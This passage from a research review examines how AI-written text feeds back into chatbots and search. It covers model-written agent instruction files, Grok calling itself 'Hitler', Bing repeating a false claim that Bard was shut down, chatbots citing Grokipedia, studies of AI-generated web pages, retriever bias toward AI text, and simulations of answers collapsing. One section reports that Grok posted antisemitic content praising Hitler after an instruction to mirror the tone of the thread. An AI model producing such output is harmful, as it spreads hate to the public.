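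### Instruction files that models write

Programming agents often read a file that describes the project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Several tools have a command that makes the model write this file, and every later session then starts with the model's description. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems and found that they load such files differently. Mistral Vibe puts the project's main file in the prompt and adds files from subfolders when the agent reads something there. OpenHands also accepts files made for other systems, so a description written by one company's model can end up in the prompt of another company's model.

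*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four agents worked on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller ones, with and without a file that the model had written. The files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The files also raised costs by 20% and 23%. The agents followed the files' instructions, so they explored the code more and ran more tests, but they didn't solve more tasks.

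Files written by the projects' developers did significantly better than the model-written ones, although their 2.4% gain over having no file could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a model writes its file from the code, so the file contains little that a later session couldn't find there. A developer may know things that the code doesn't show, such as which conventions the team cares about. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting developer-written ones to requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already cover.

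The test was limited to models from 2025 and to one attempt by each agent at each task. The models also wrote every file fresh from the current code, so the results don't cover a file that an agent keeps revising for months while the project changes.

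## Chatbots that found AI-written answers through web search

Web search can return a model's old output to it, even if nobody stored the text for that purpose. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Journalists quote its replies, other users turn them into jokes, and all of this becomes searchable. In July 2025, a new version of Grok gave its surname as Hitler after a web search returned such material.

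### How Grok came by a surname

On 8 July 2025 Grok wrote a series of antisemitic posts on X, praised Adolf Hitler and "proudly" embraced the name MechaHitler, as Czopek (2025) documented for PolitiFact. xAI blamed an update from the night before that had mistakenly restored some old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours. One of these instructions was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said this had made Grok follow earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones. Some of those posts may have been Grok's own, in which case its output was affecting its replies before any search took place.

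Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. A few days later, users of Grok 4 Heavy gave it the prompt "return your surname and no other text". TechIssuesToday (2025) reported that it answered "Hitler", a reply one user had posted on 13 July. xAI said on 15 July that Grok searched the internet because it has no surname, and found "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'"

The returning text therefore came from an earlier model with the same name, through people who had quoted it. The evidence that a search took place is xAI's statement. The prompt limited the answer to a surname, which left no room for a citation that outsiders could check.

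### Why questions about the model itself are exposed

Other records of Grok 4's searches make xAI's explanation plausible. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 wrote that it had no personal opinions, searched for Musk's views and answered "Israel". In a run of the same question posted by another user, it looked for Grok's own posts on X, found no recent ones, searched the web for Grok's stance and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok 4 ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. These are single runs of a system whose answers vary, but in two of them the word "you" apparently led it to search for its own views or its owner's.

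Grok has no surname, so the closest matches to a search for it were pages about what Grok had called itself. Most questions have evidence outside the model. For example, maps and survey records still contain the right height for a mountain when a chatbot gets it wrong. The pages about Grok were also a biased sample, because journalists report a chatbot's strangest answers and ignore the ordinary ones. Grok 4's weights could not have helped much either. Musk had planned its release before the posts, and it came out a day after them, so its training probably included little or nothing about the episode.

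xAI's fix was to change the standing instructions that Grok receives, which Willison also reproduced. One new line tells Grok to rely on its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another tells it that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" about its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added "even when asked". The company said it was monitoring the results but gave no test of them.

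The new lines don't remove the pages from the web, so another company's chatbot can still find those pages when someone asks about Grok. Another drawback is that Grok must now distrust news reports about its own behaviour, which are among the best sources for a user who wants to know what happened on 8 July.

### Bing and the end of Bard

A similar chain had formed in March 2023, the week Google launched its chatbot Bard. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traced it to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where someone joked that Google had shut Bard down and someone else used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure. A Twitter user then asked Bard how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard answered that it had already been shut down on 21 March for lack of adoption, and cited the Hacker News comment. The exchange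 spread on Twitter, a journalist wrote an article about the mistake, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot cited that article as evidence that Bard had been shut down.

The journalist described the experience in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023). The headline of the original article had called Bard's claim an "obvious mistake". After about a day, Bing declined to comment on the subject. Later it answered correctly that Bard was still running and cited the same article, so the article had contained the information for a correct answer from the start. Bing's earlier answer had kept the claim but dropped the attribution to Bard, much as the chain of summaries dropped Robert Tran's name and turned his complaint into a fact.

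Bard ran on Google's LaMDA model and Bing on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the error passed from one company's model to another's. ChatGPT, which wrote the fake coverage, is also an OpenAI product. If Bard took its remark about adoption from that coverage, some of the text went from one OpenAI model to another through Bard, but neither account establishes this.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and that Musk presents as an alternative to Wikipedia. Paoli (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* that Grokipedia uses material from Wikipedia. EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move* reports that it had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026 and describes unreliable sources, factual errors and political bias in them.

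Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that, in tests, The Guardian found GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, using it as a source. According to Dataconomy, the model did not cite Grokipedia when asked about subjects where the site's errors were well known, such as HIV and AIDS, but did on more obscure ones, including claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that The Guardian had already debunked. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports that Google's Gemini and AI search features did too, but describes the site as still a minor source overall.

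In all these cases, one company's model wrote the text and another company's model read it. The topics tended to be obscure, as in the surname case, and a page has more influence when few others compete with it. Unlike in that case, the text's origin was visible, because the site's name points to Grok. The site's dependence on Wikipedia is harder to see. EDMO cites a PolitiFact finding that many entries come almost entirely from Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both sites may seem to have two sources when it has one.

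### How many cited pages are AI-written

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, estimated how often ChatGPT cites AI-written text. They collected the pages it cited for about a thousand questions in January 2026, repeated this in early June, and ran the pages through an AI-text detector. The table shows the share of pages they classed as AI-generated.

| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
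|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| General advice, such as how to improve a personal brand | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |

The totals depend heavily on the choice of questions. There were 843 comparison questions and only 159 general ones. If both types had counted equally, the January total would have been about 31%. The total also rose by less than the figure for either type, probably because general questions supplied a larger share of the pages in June, which held the total down.

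Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing agency Graphite, adapted many of the questions from popular search keywords. They note that marketers especially target comparisons, so companies have a reason to publish pages that answer them. Druck and Smith left out factual questions with a single right answer and questions that ChatGPT answered without searching the web. The figures therefore describe a commercially important kind of question and can't be applied to everything people ask ChatGPT.

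The detector was GPTZero, which measures how predictable a text's words are and how much that predictability varies. Druck and Smith counted a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labeled it "AI" or "Mixed". In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.36% of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.07% of articles that the researchers had generated. In an independent test by the research group Epoch AI, it flagged none of 495 human passages and missed 1% of plain AI text. When models imitated a particular author's style, it missed 11%, or 8.8% if "Mixed" counts as a detection.

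These error rates allow a correction:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here q is the share of pages flagged, f is the share of human pages wrongly flagged, m is the share of AI pages missed, and p is the corrected share. With Graphite's error rates, a flagged share of 38.9% gives a corrected share of 38.1%. If GPTZero missed 8.8% of the AI pages, the corrected share would be 41.8%.

The measured errors change the result by only a few points, but pages that both a model and a person worked on are a bigger problem. Graphite did not test model-written drafts that a person had edited, and a "Mixed" page may be mostly a person's work. Both tests also used articles or other continuous prose, while the pages cited for a question about restaurants may include lists and business listings.

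Graphite also cites a separate study of its own, which found that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the 38.9% figure, although the two studies may differ in their questions and dates.

### The web as a whole

For comparison, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two detectors and estimated the errors of each, partly from old snapshots in which nearly every page flagged as AI-written had to be a false alarm.

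The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% on the most prominent sites.

ChatGPT's 42.7% in June is higher than any of these, but that doesn't prove it is more likely to cite a page because AI wrote it. Questions about the best products lead to commercial sites, and probably to recent pages, where AI text is more common anyway. For the general questions, the share among cited pages was 27.5%, below the estimate for English pages. The two studies also used different detectors. Whether search rankings favour AI-written text is a separate question.

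The choice of baseline matters even more. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applied one of Visokay and colleagues' detectors to 490,000 English pages from the same archive and found strong signs of AI authorship on only about 10% of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, according to Pew's methodology. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors and explicitly included edited text, which probably explains much of the gap between their estimates. The pages ChatGPT cited were more than four times as likely to be AI-written as an average English page if the baseline is Pew's 10%, but only 1.3 times as likely if it is 32.8%.

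The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that AI has written about half of new English articles since early 2025, with little change. Visokay and colleagues found that the share across all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Suppose that a fixed fraction r of the web's pages is replaced each year, and that a share f of the new pages is AI-written. The overall share p then grows by about

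r × (f − p)

points a year. With f at 50%, growth should slow by a quarter as p goes from 10% to 20%. Faster growth requires some other change, such as more rapid turnover, more editing of existing pages, or the spread of AI writing to pages that aren't articles. Graphite's sample would miss the last of these because it contained only articles.

None of these estimates identifies which model wrote a page. A page that GPTZero labels "AI" may come from Claude, Gemini or an old version of ChatGPT, and the model may have worked from a person's notes. Druck and Smith use "self-authored" only for a page that the same model generated from its own answer, as in their simulations of repeated retrieval, and they could not tell how many of the real pages fit that description. A detector can also miss a model's influence. News reports about MechaHitler would normally count as human-written, although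 the name that Grok 4 picked up came from Grok. An article would normally count as human-written too if its writer asked ChatGPT for the best films ever made and wrote about its list without copying a sentence.

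## Search rankings as AI-written pages multiply

Retrievers normally ignore who wrote a page, so if search rankings favour AI-written pages, the preference has to come from the text itself. The retriever's scoring method determines where that preference could enter.

### Matching words and matching meaning

Many search systems still match words, using a formula called BM25. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, give the score of a document d for a query q as

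Σ log[(N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5)] × (k + 1) f(w) / (k(1 − b + b|d|/L) + f(w))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. N is the number of documents in the collection, n(w) is the number that contain the word, and f(w) is how often it occurs in the document d. |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that occurs in 99 of them has a weight of 4.6, and a word that occurs in 2,000 has a weight of 1.4. The second factor limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. In a document of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two, and never more than 2.2.

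BM25 favours pages that use the same words as the query, so a page that mentions only "barcode readers" gets no credit for the word "scanner". Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. Llama tended to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". With queries written by people, BM25 preferred the human-written documents in all eight collections. With GPT-4's queries, this preference shrank in all eight and slightly reversed in three. BM25's preference had a correlation of 0.95 with how closely each set of documents matched the queries in word frequencies. The result matters for RAG, where a model often writes the search query.

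The newer, neural retrievers score a document by multiplying its list of numbers, called an embedding, with the query's:

s(q, d) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ

Here a₁ to aₘ represent the query and b₁ to bₘ represent the document. "Scanner" and "barcode reader" can now match because training places texts with similar meanings close together. Developers usually start from a language model and train it on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. The most common source of these pairs is MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions. Training raises the scores of the marked passages and lowers the scores of others.

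The retriever computes a document's numbers before it sees any query, and these numbers can reflect style as well as content. If the marked passages tend to share a style, the retriever may learn to favour that style regardless of the question.

### Twenty synthetic pages per question

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, by Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company Naver, simulated a web that fills up with AI text. The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each through Google. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining a random selection of the ten originals. It was told to act as a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. The researchers added one of these pages per question in each of 20 rounds.

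The study tracked three rates. The pool contamination rate is the share of all available pages that are AI-written. The exposure contamination rate is the AI-written share of the top ten results, and the citation contamination rate is the AI-written share of the pages that the answering model cites. One set of runs ranked the pages with BM25 and another with GPT-5-nano.

| AI pages added | Share of pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, GPT | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT |
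|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Random ranking would have given synthetic pages the same share of the top ten as they had of the pool. But after round 20, each synthetic page had about a 40% chance of reaching BM25's top ten, compared with about 19% for each original. By the last round, BM25's exposure rate was slightly higher than the GPT ranker's, although the paper describes the GPT ranker's as consistently higher.

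Synthetic pages made up 87% of the answering model's citations with BM25 and 82% with the GPT ranker, even higher than their share of the search results. GPT-5-nano wrote the synthetic pages and was also the answering model, so it may have favoured its own writing. Druck and Smith tested this possibility separately.

The answers' accuracy barely changed, and with 1,000 questions, differences of one or two points could be chance. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed that about eight of the ten results were now synthetic. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in source diversity, although they measured only where the pages came from, not how much their content differed. The concern is still reasonable because all 20 synthetic pages drew on the same ten originals, so several could repeat one original's mistake and look like independent confirmation.

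### Why the synthetic pages did well

These results can't show that either ranker ranks text higher because AI wrote it, since the synthetic pages had other advantages. The model had built them from pages that Google already ranked highly and had added keywords that raise BM25 scores. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, also judged more of them correct (66.8%, compared with 51.7% of the originals). A fairer comparison would have people write articles from the same originals with the same instructions.

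If the original and synthetic pages in BM25's top ten were each correct as often as average for their kind, the share of correct pages there would have risen from 52% to about 64%. Yet answer accuracy hardly improved, probably because the synthetic pages mostly repeated correct answers that at least one original page already contained.

In a separate simulation, the added pages were deliberately misleading. The model wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced names and other facts with plausible but wrong ones. When these pages made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of BM25's top ten places, down from 24% when they made up half of it. With the GPT ranker, they took less than 0.1%. The answering model cited almost none of those in BM25's top ten, so they made up only 0.5% of its citations. Its accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

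Yu and colleagues credit the GPT ranker with detecting the bad pages, but it is unclear what the ranker detected. The judging model rated 38% of these pages correct, and the ranker rejected nearly all of those as well. It may have rejected pages for their clickbait style, or because they matched the questions less closely than the pages Google had selected. A well-written false page built from the originals would have been a harder test.

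### An earlier simulation in which the answers came back

Unlike Yu and colleagues' simulation, the one in *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) added the models' answers to the pool of documents. The team started with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four standard test sets. Five models, including GPT-3.5, first answered the questions without searching, and the team added their answers to the collection. In every later round, the models searched the enlarged collection and answered again, and the team added the new answers too. The team removed phrases that would identify a text as a model's work.

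The first batch added only five texts per question. These took 20% to 58% of the top five places under BM25, depending on the test set, and 81% to 86% under BGE, a neural retriever. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Five models can add 50 texts per question in ten rounds, each a direct answer to the question, which makes the low human share less surprising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI texts may have ranked highly because they were more relevant.

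The accuracy of the answers stayed about the same, as in the later study. But the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell, usually after rising with the first batch. Between the first round and the last, it dropped by an average of 21.4% on one test set and 19.4% on another.

The two results are compatible because the questions split into two groups. When the models answered correctly, their answers filled the top results with more correct text, which can't raise the measure once one result is correct. When they answered wrongly, their answers pushed the remaining correct documents out of the top results. In later rounds, less than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. Accuracy therefore stayed stable, even though a person looking for the answer to a question the models got wrong was now less likely to find it.

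The top results also became more alike. Chen and colleagues measured how many three-word sequences the results shared, and this overlap rose over the rounds before levelling off. The rise in overlap is more direct evidence of falling diversity than a count of synthetic pages.

### The same passage in two versions

To test whether retrievers prefer AI text regardless of what it says, researchers need human and AI versions with the same meaning. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact collection and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from NQ320K. Reviewers who didn't know which version was which compared 50 pairs from each collection, and judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. The team then put both versions into one collection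 and ran the original questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a relevant passage of each kind ranked first.

| Retriever | SciFact, human | SciFact, AI | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| TAS-B | 20.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Contriever | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |

The three neural retrievers tended to rank the AI versions higher, which Dai and colleagues called source bias. BM25 tended to favor the human versions, though not in the top position when ChatGPT had rewritten the abstracts. The bias was stronger in programs that reorder an initial list of results. One of them, monoT5, reordered BM25's results for SciFact and put a relevant AI version first for 39.7% of questions and a relevant human version first for 19.7%.

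### Predictable text

Dai and colleagues suspected that neural retrievers find AI text easier to process because it is more predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

PPL(d) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | context))

where p(wᵢ | context) is the probability that a language model gives to the token wᵢ. If it gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Models tend to choose probable words, so their texts usually have low perplexity.

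*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable texts with nearly the same meaning, and the retrieval model ANCE scored them higher. Across the temperatures, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested.

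The team also tried to isolate the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. It first predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and then predicts the retriever's score from that perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. In two others it was positive, though not significantly so. The method also has a weakness. With only two kinds of author, the estimate comes down to

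(average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity)

It therefore attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, even if another feature of AI writing caused it. The temperature experiment is better evidence, but temperature can also change a text's vocabulary and structure.

Wang and colleagues concluded that source bias is inherent in retrievers built on language models, because learning to predict words and learning to match documents push the model in similar directions. If so, the bias should exist before a retriever is trained on any relevance labels, and training on different labels should not reverse it.

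### What the training labels teach

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked both predictions on the two collections from the original study by comparing retrievers before and after training on relevance labels. The table shows the results for one retriever, Contriever. Each figure is the percentage of questions where a relevant human version ranked first minus the percentage where a relevant AI version did, expressed as a percentage of the average of the two. Positive figures mean a preference for human text.

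| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human versions from the collection tested | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| AI versions from the collection tested | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever initially preferred human text but came to prefer AI text after training on MS MARCO. Training on the Wikipedia passages made all four retrievers in the study prefer human text on that collection, which is hard to explain if a bias toward AI text is inherent. Some of the other retrievers already strongly preferred AI text on one of the collections before they were trained with labels, and training on MS MARCO sometimes weakened that preference. Contriever is the clearest case because several of the others also became much worse at finding relevant passages after training on MS MARCO.

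Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity as the retriever itself might measure it. They attached a word-predicting component to the trained retriever and checked whether the retriever gave the more predictable version in each pair the higher score. It did so about half the time. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, although the training had reversed the retriever's preference. The attached component came from a different model and so may have measured perplexity poorly, but the result does not support the perplexity explanation.

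The larger of the two 2026 studies, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), was by some of the researchers who had studied BM25. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 sets of questions. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and question set, though a few of the differences could be chance. The others gave mixed results. The team also took three retrievers that had not been trained on such labels and trained them on MS MARCO. Before this training, they favoured AI text in 16 of 42 combinations, and afterwards in 38.

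They also propose a reason. Passages that people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO were more predictable than the rest of the collection and used slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differed from human originals in the same two ways. In theory, the best possible score for this kind of training is

s(q, d) = log[p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q)] + C(q)

where p₊ is the probability that d appears as a relevant example for the query, p₋ is the probability that it appears as an irrelevant one, and C(q) is the same for every document. Any feature that is more common among the relevant examples can therefore raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with the question.

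One experiment changed only the irrelevant examples used to train the retriever. In one version, these were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so they came from the same pool as the relevant examples and had a similar style. In another, they were unmarked passages from the wider collection that resembled correct results. On a scale from −1, for only AI text in the top five, to +1, for only human text, the average preference was −0.023 in the first version and −0.109 in the second. Most of the bias disappeared when style could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant examples, but the retriever also became less accurate.

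Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) found the same kind of learning in a study that didn't involve AI text, *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* They put the meaningless string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on these documents had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the string, while BM25 did not. The researchers also found a similar preference for comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics in three strong existing retrievers. Many AI-written articles would fit that description.

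The evidence now favours the training labels over perplexity as the main explanation. Perplexity may still be one of the features that retrievers learn from those labels. But across 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and the scores, so it explains at most about a tenth of a percent of the variation. They call the labels a contributor, not the sole cause, which is fair because some retrievers lean towards AI text without training on them. None of these studies tested a commercial search engine's ranking system.

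Source bias also seems too small to explain the simulations by itself. In the first round of Chen and colleagues' simulation, AI text took 81% of BGE's top five places for Natural Questions queries. When Huang and colleagues used a version of BGE to rank paired passages for queries from the same collection, AI text got only about 54%, with higher places counting for more. Most of the advantage in the simulation probably came from the number of AI texts and how directly they answered the questions.

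## A model that retrieves articles written from its own answers

A ranking determines which pages reach the prompt, and the model then combines them into an answer. Druck and Smith simulated cases where some of these pages are self-authored references, articles that the model generated from its own earlier answer to the same question. In 1,216 of their 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time.

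### From ten lists of streamers to one

One of Druck and Smith's questions was who the best current streamers are on Twitch, a live video site. They gave GPT-5.2 six web pages on the subject and asked it ten times. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. The researchers then had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the six pages with it, and asked the question ten more times. They repeated this round after round.

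By the fifth round, all ten answers named exactly the same people. xQc was in every answer, while Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, had disappeared. The list stayed fixed for the rest of the run, but who was on it depended partly on chance. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times, different streamers remained on the list each time.

### How the simulations worked

Every simulation began with pages that a commercial system had cited for the question in January 2026. These came from ChatGPT for the OpenAI models and from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for Gemini and Claude. In each round the model answered ten times. It then turned one or more of those answers into articles, under an instruction to expand the answer without changing it. The prompt showed the references in random order and without their web addresses. The researchers put the articles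 back in three ways:

- **Replace all.** Articles written from the latest answers replaced every reference in each of ten rounds.
- **Replace one.** One article replaced one original page per round, so the originals were gone by the tenth of 20 rounds.
- **Searched pool.** One article per round joined a pool that also contained the original pages, and a retriever chose the ten most relevant passages from the pool. This ran for up to 30 rounds.

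The searched pool is the most realistic of these, because an article can affect the answer only if the retriever selects it.

For comparison questions, such as the one about streamers, Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named the same set of people, products or places. This test is harder to pass when the list is long. If each item had a 99.5% chance of appearing in any one answer, all ten answers would match 78% of the time for a list of five items, but 37% of the time for a list of 20.

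Answers to general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, contain no list to compare, so GPT-5.2 judged whether pairs of answers were paraphrases. It checked ten of the 45 possible pairs, and all ten had to pass. If two of the 45 differed, a sample of ten would miss both about 60% of the time, so some of these answers may have varied slightly more than the label suggests.

In a control run, the researchers added no articles and the answers did not collapse, so asking the same question repeatedly is not enough to cause the effect. Druck and Smith did not simulate adding new pages written by people, because that would have required many more assumptions. The control therefore can't show whether a new human-written article would also have made the answers more alike.

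New pages of any kind can change a model's answers. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, made a collection of ordinary web text seven times larger and compared a model's answers to 400 questions before and after. The expansion changed the meaning of about 10% more answers than asking again with the same collection did, although accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The study did not measure whether answers became less varied, so it does not supply the missing control.

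### Results by simulation and model

The table gives the percentage of questions with collapsed answers in the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles, and in the last round.

| Simulation | Model | Comparisons, first round | Comparisons, last round | General, first round | General, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
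| Replace one | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Replace one | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| Replace one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 11.1 | 97.8 |
| Searched pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |
| Searched pool | GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 73.9 | 7.8 | 83.3 |

Across all the simulations, about 8% of the questions had collapsed answers from the start, so the articles account for most of the 79.6%. The searched pool with GPT-5.2 has the most influence on this total because it supplied 844 of the 1,528 simulations. The share of answer pairs that were paraphrases, a less strict measure, also rose, from 22% to 89% in one of the experiments with GPT-5.2.

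Gemini was the model most resistant to collapse. Its answers to comparison questions had collapsed in 80% of cases by the last round, but over the whole run they were collapsed only 44% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. Gemini and Claude started from pages cited in AI Overviews, while GPT-5.2 Chat started from pages cited by ChatGPT, so comparisons with GPT-5.2 Chat are rough. Most questions also ran only once in a given setup, because a simulation often cost $5 or more.

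Druck and Smith's employer, Graphite, has a commercial interest in the subject. It advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). Graphite's own version of the study, *AI Search Collapse*, links to the raw data, so others can check the counts. No one seems to have independently repeated the simulations yet.

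### Why chance alone is too slow

Druck and Smith compare the process to reweighting a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2, and reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss any particular number about 16% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a speed for the loss. Suppose that a model names a streamer with probability p, where p is the share of the references that name that streamer. If ten new articles replace all the references, the new share p′ satisfies

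average of p′(1 − p′) = (1 − 1/10) × p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much the answers vary. It is highest when half of them name the streamer and zero when all or none do. Chance would therefore remove a tenth of the variation per round, leaving about 66% of it in round five and 39% in round ten. The real answers narrowed much faster. By round five of the replace-all simulation, all ten of GPT-5.2 Chat's answers to a question about the best video games ever made named the same games.

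The model must therefore have exaggerated differences between the references. Druck and Smith found direct evidence of this in questions with ten references. An item tended to appear in more answers than references, and the number of answers levelled off once about five references mentioned it. An item in half the references could appear in nearly every answer, and the next articles would repeat it.

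This narrowing resembles the model collapse that training can cause. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) describes that damage as irreversible and finds that models lose the ability to produce rarer content. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the articles written from the model's answers and restoring the original pages should bring back the varied answers.

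### The effect of a single page

In the replace-one simulation, the model's second-round prompt contained one self-authored article, which made up 10% to 20% of the references. Answers collapsed for 22.8% of the comparison questions in that round, up from 3% in the first. They collapsed for 28.7% when self-authored articles had replaced every reference. With 101 questions in each group, the difference between 22.8% and 28.7% is only six questions and could be chance. For general questions, answers collapsed for 50.9% with one self-authored article and 64.9% when all the references were self-authored.

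One reason may be that all ten answers drew on the list in the same article, whereas ten articles written from ten different answers may disagree. Any page that answered the question directly and completely might have a similar effect, whoever wrote it. Druck and Smith therefore examined how often the model cited each kind of page in this second round.

| Kind of page | Citation rate |
|---|---|
| Self-authored article | 38.9% |
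| Original page classed as AI-written | 9.4% |
| Original page classed as human-written | 7.4% |

The figures are consistent with the rate being a page's share of all citations. An equal split among eight or nine references would then give each about 12%. AI authorship alone made little difference to this rate. About 40% of the original pages were AI-written, yet answers rarely collapsed before the self-authored article was added.

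The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities to check whether the self-authored articles were simply better sources. These articles scored higher than the original pages on most qualities, with the largest gap, 1.23 points, for answering the question directly. They scored the same on accuracy and slightly lower on specificity. Among the 193 pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the self-authored ones still had a higher citation rate, at 38.2% compared with 13.3% for the originals.

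They also fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

citation rate = b₀ + b₁ × self-authored + b₂ × other AI page + c₁ × score₁ + … + c₈ × score₈

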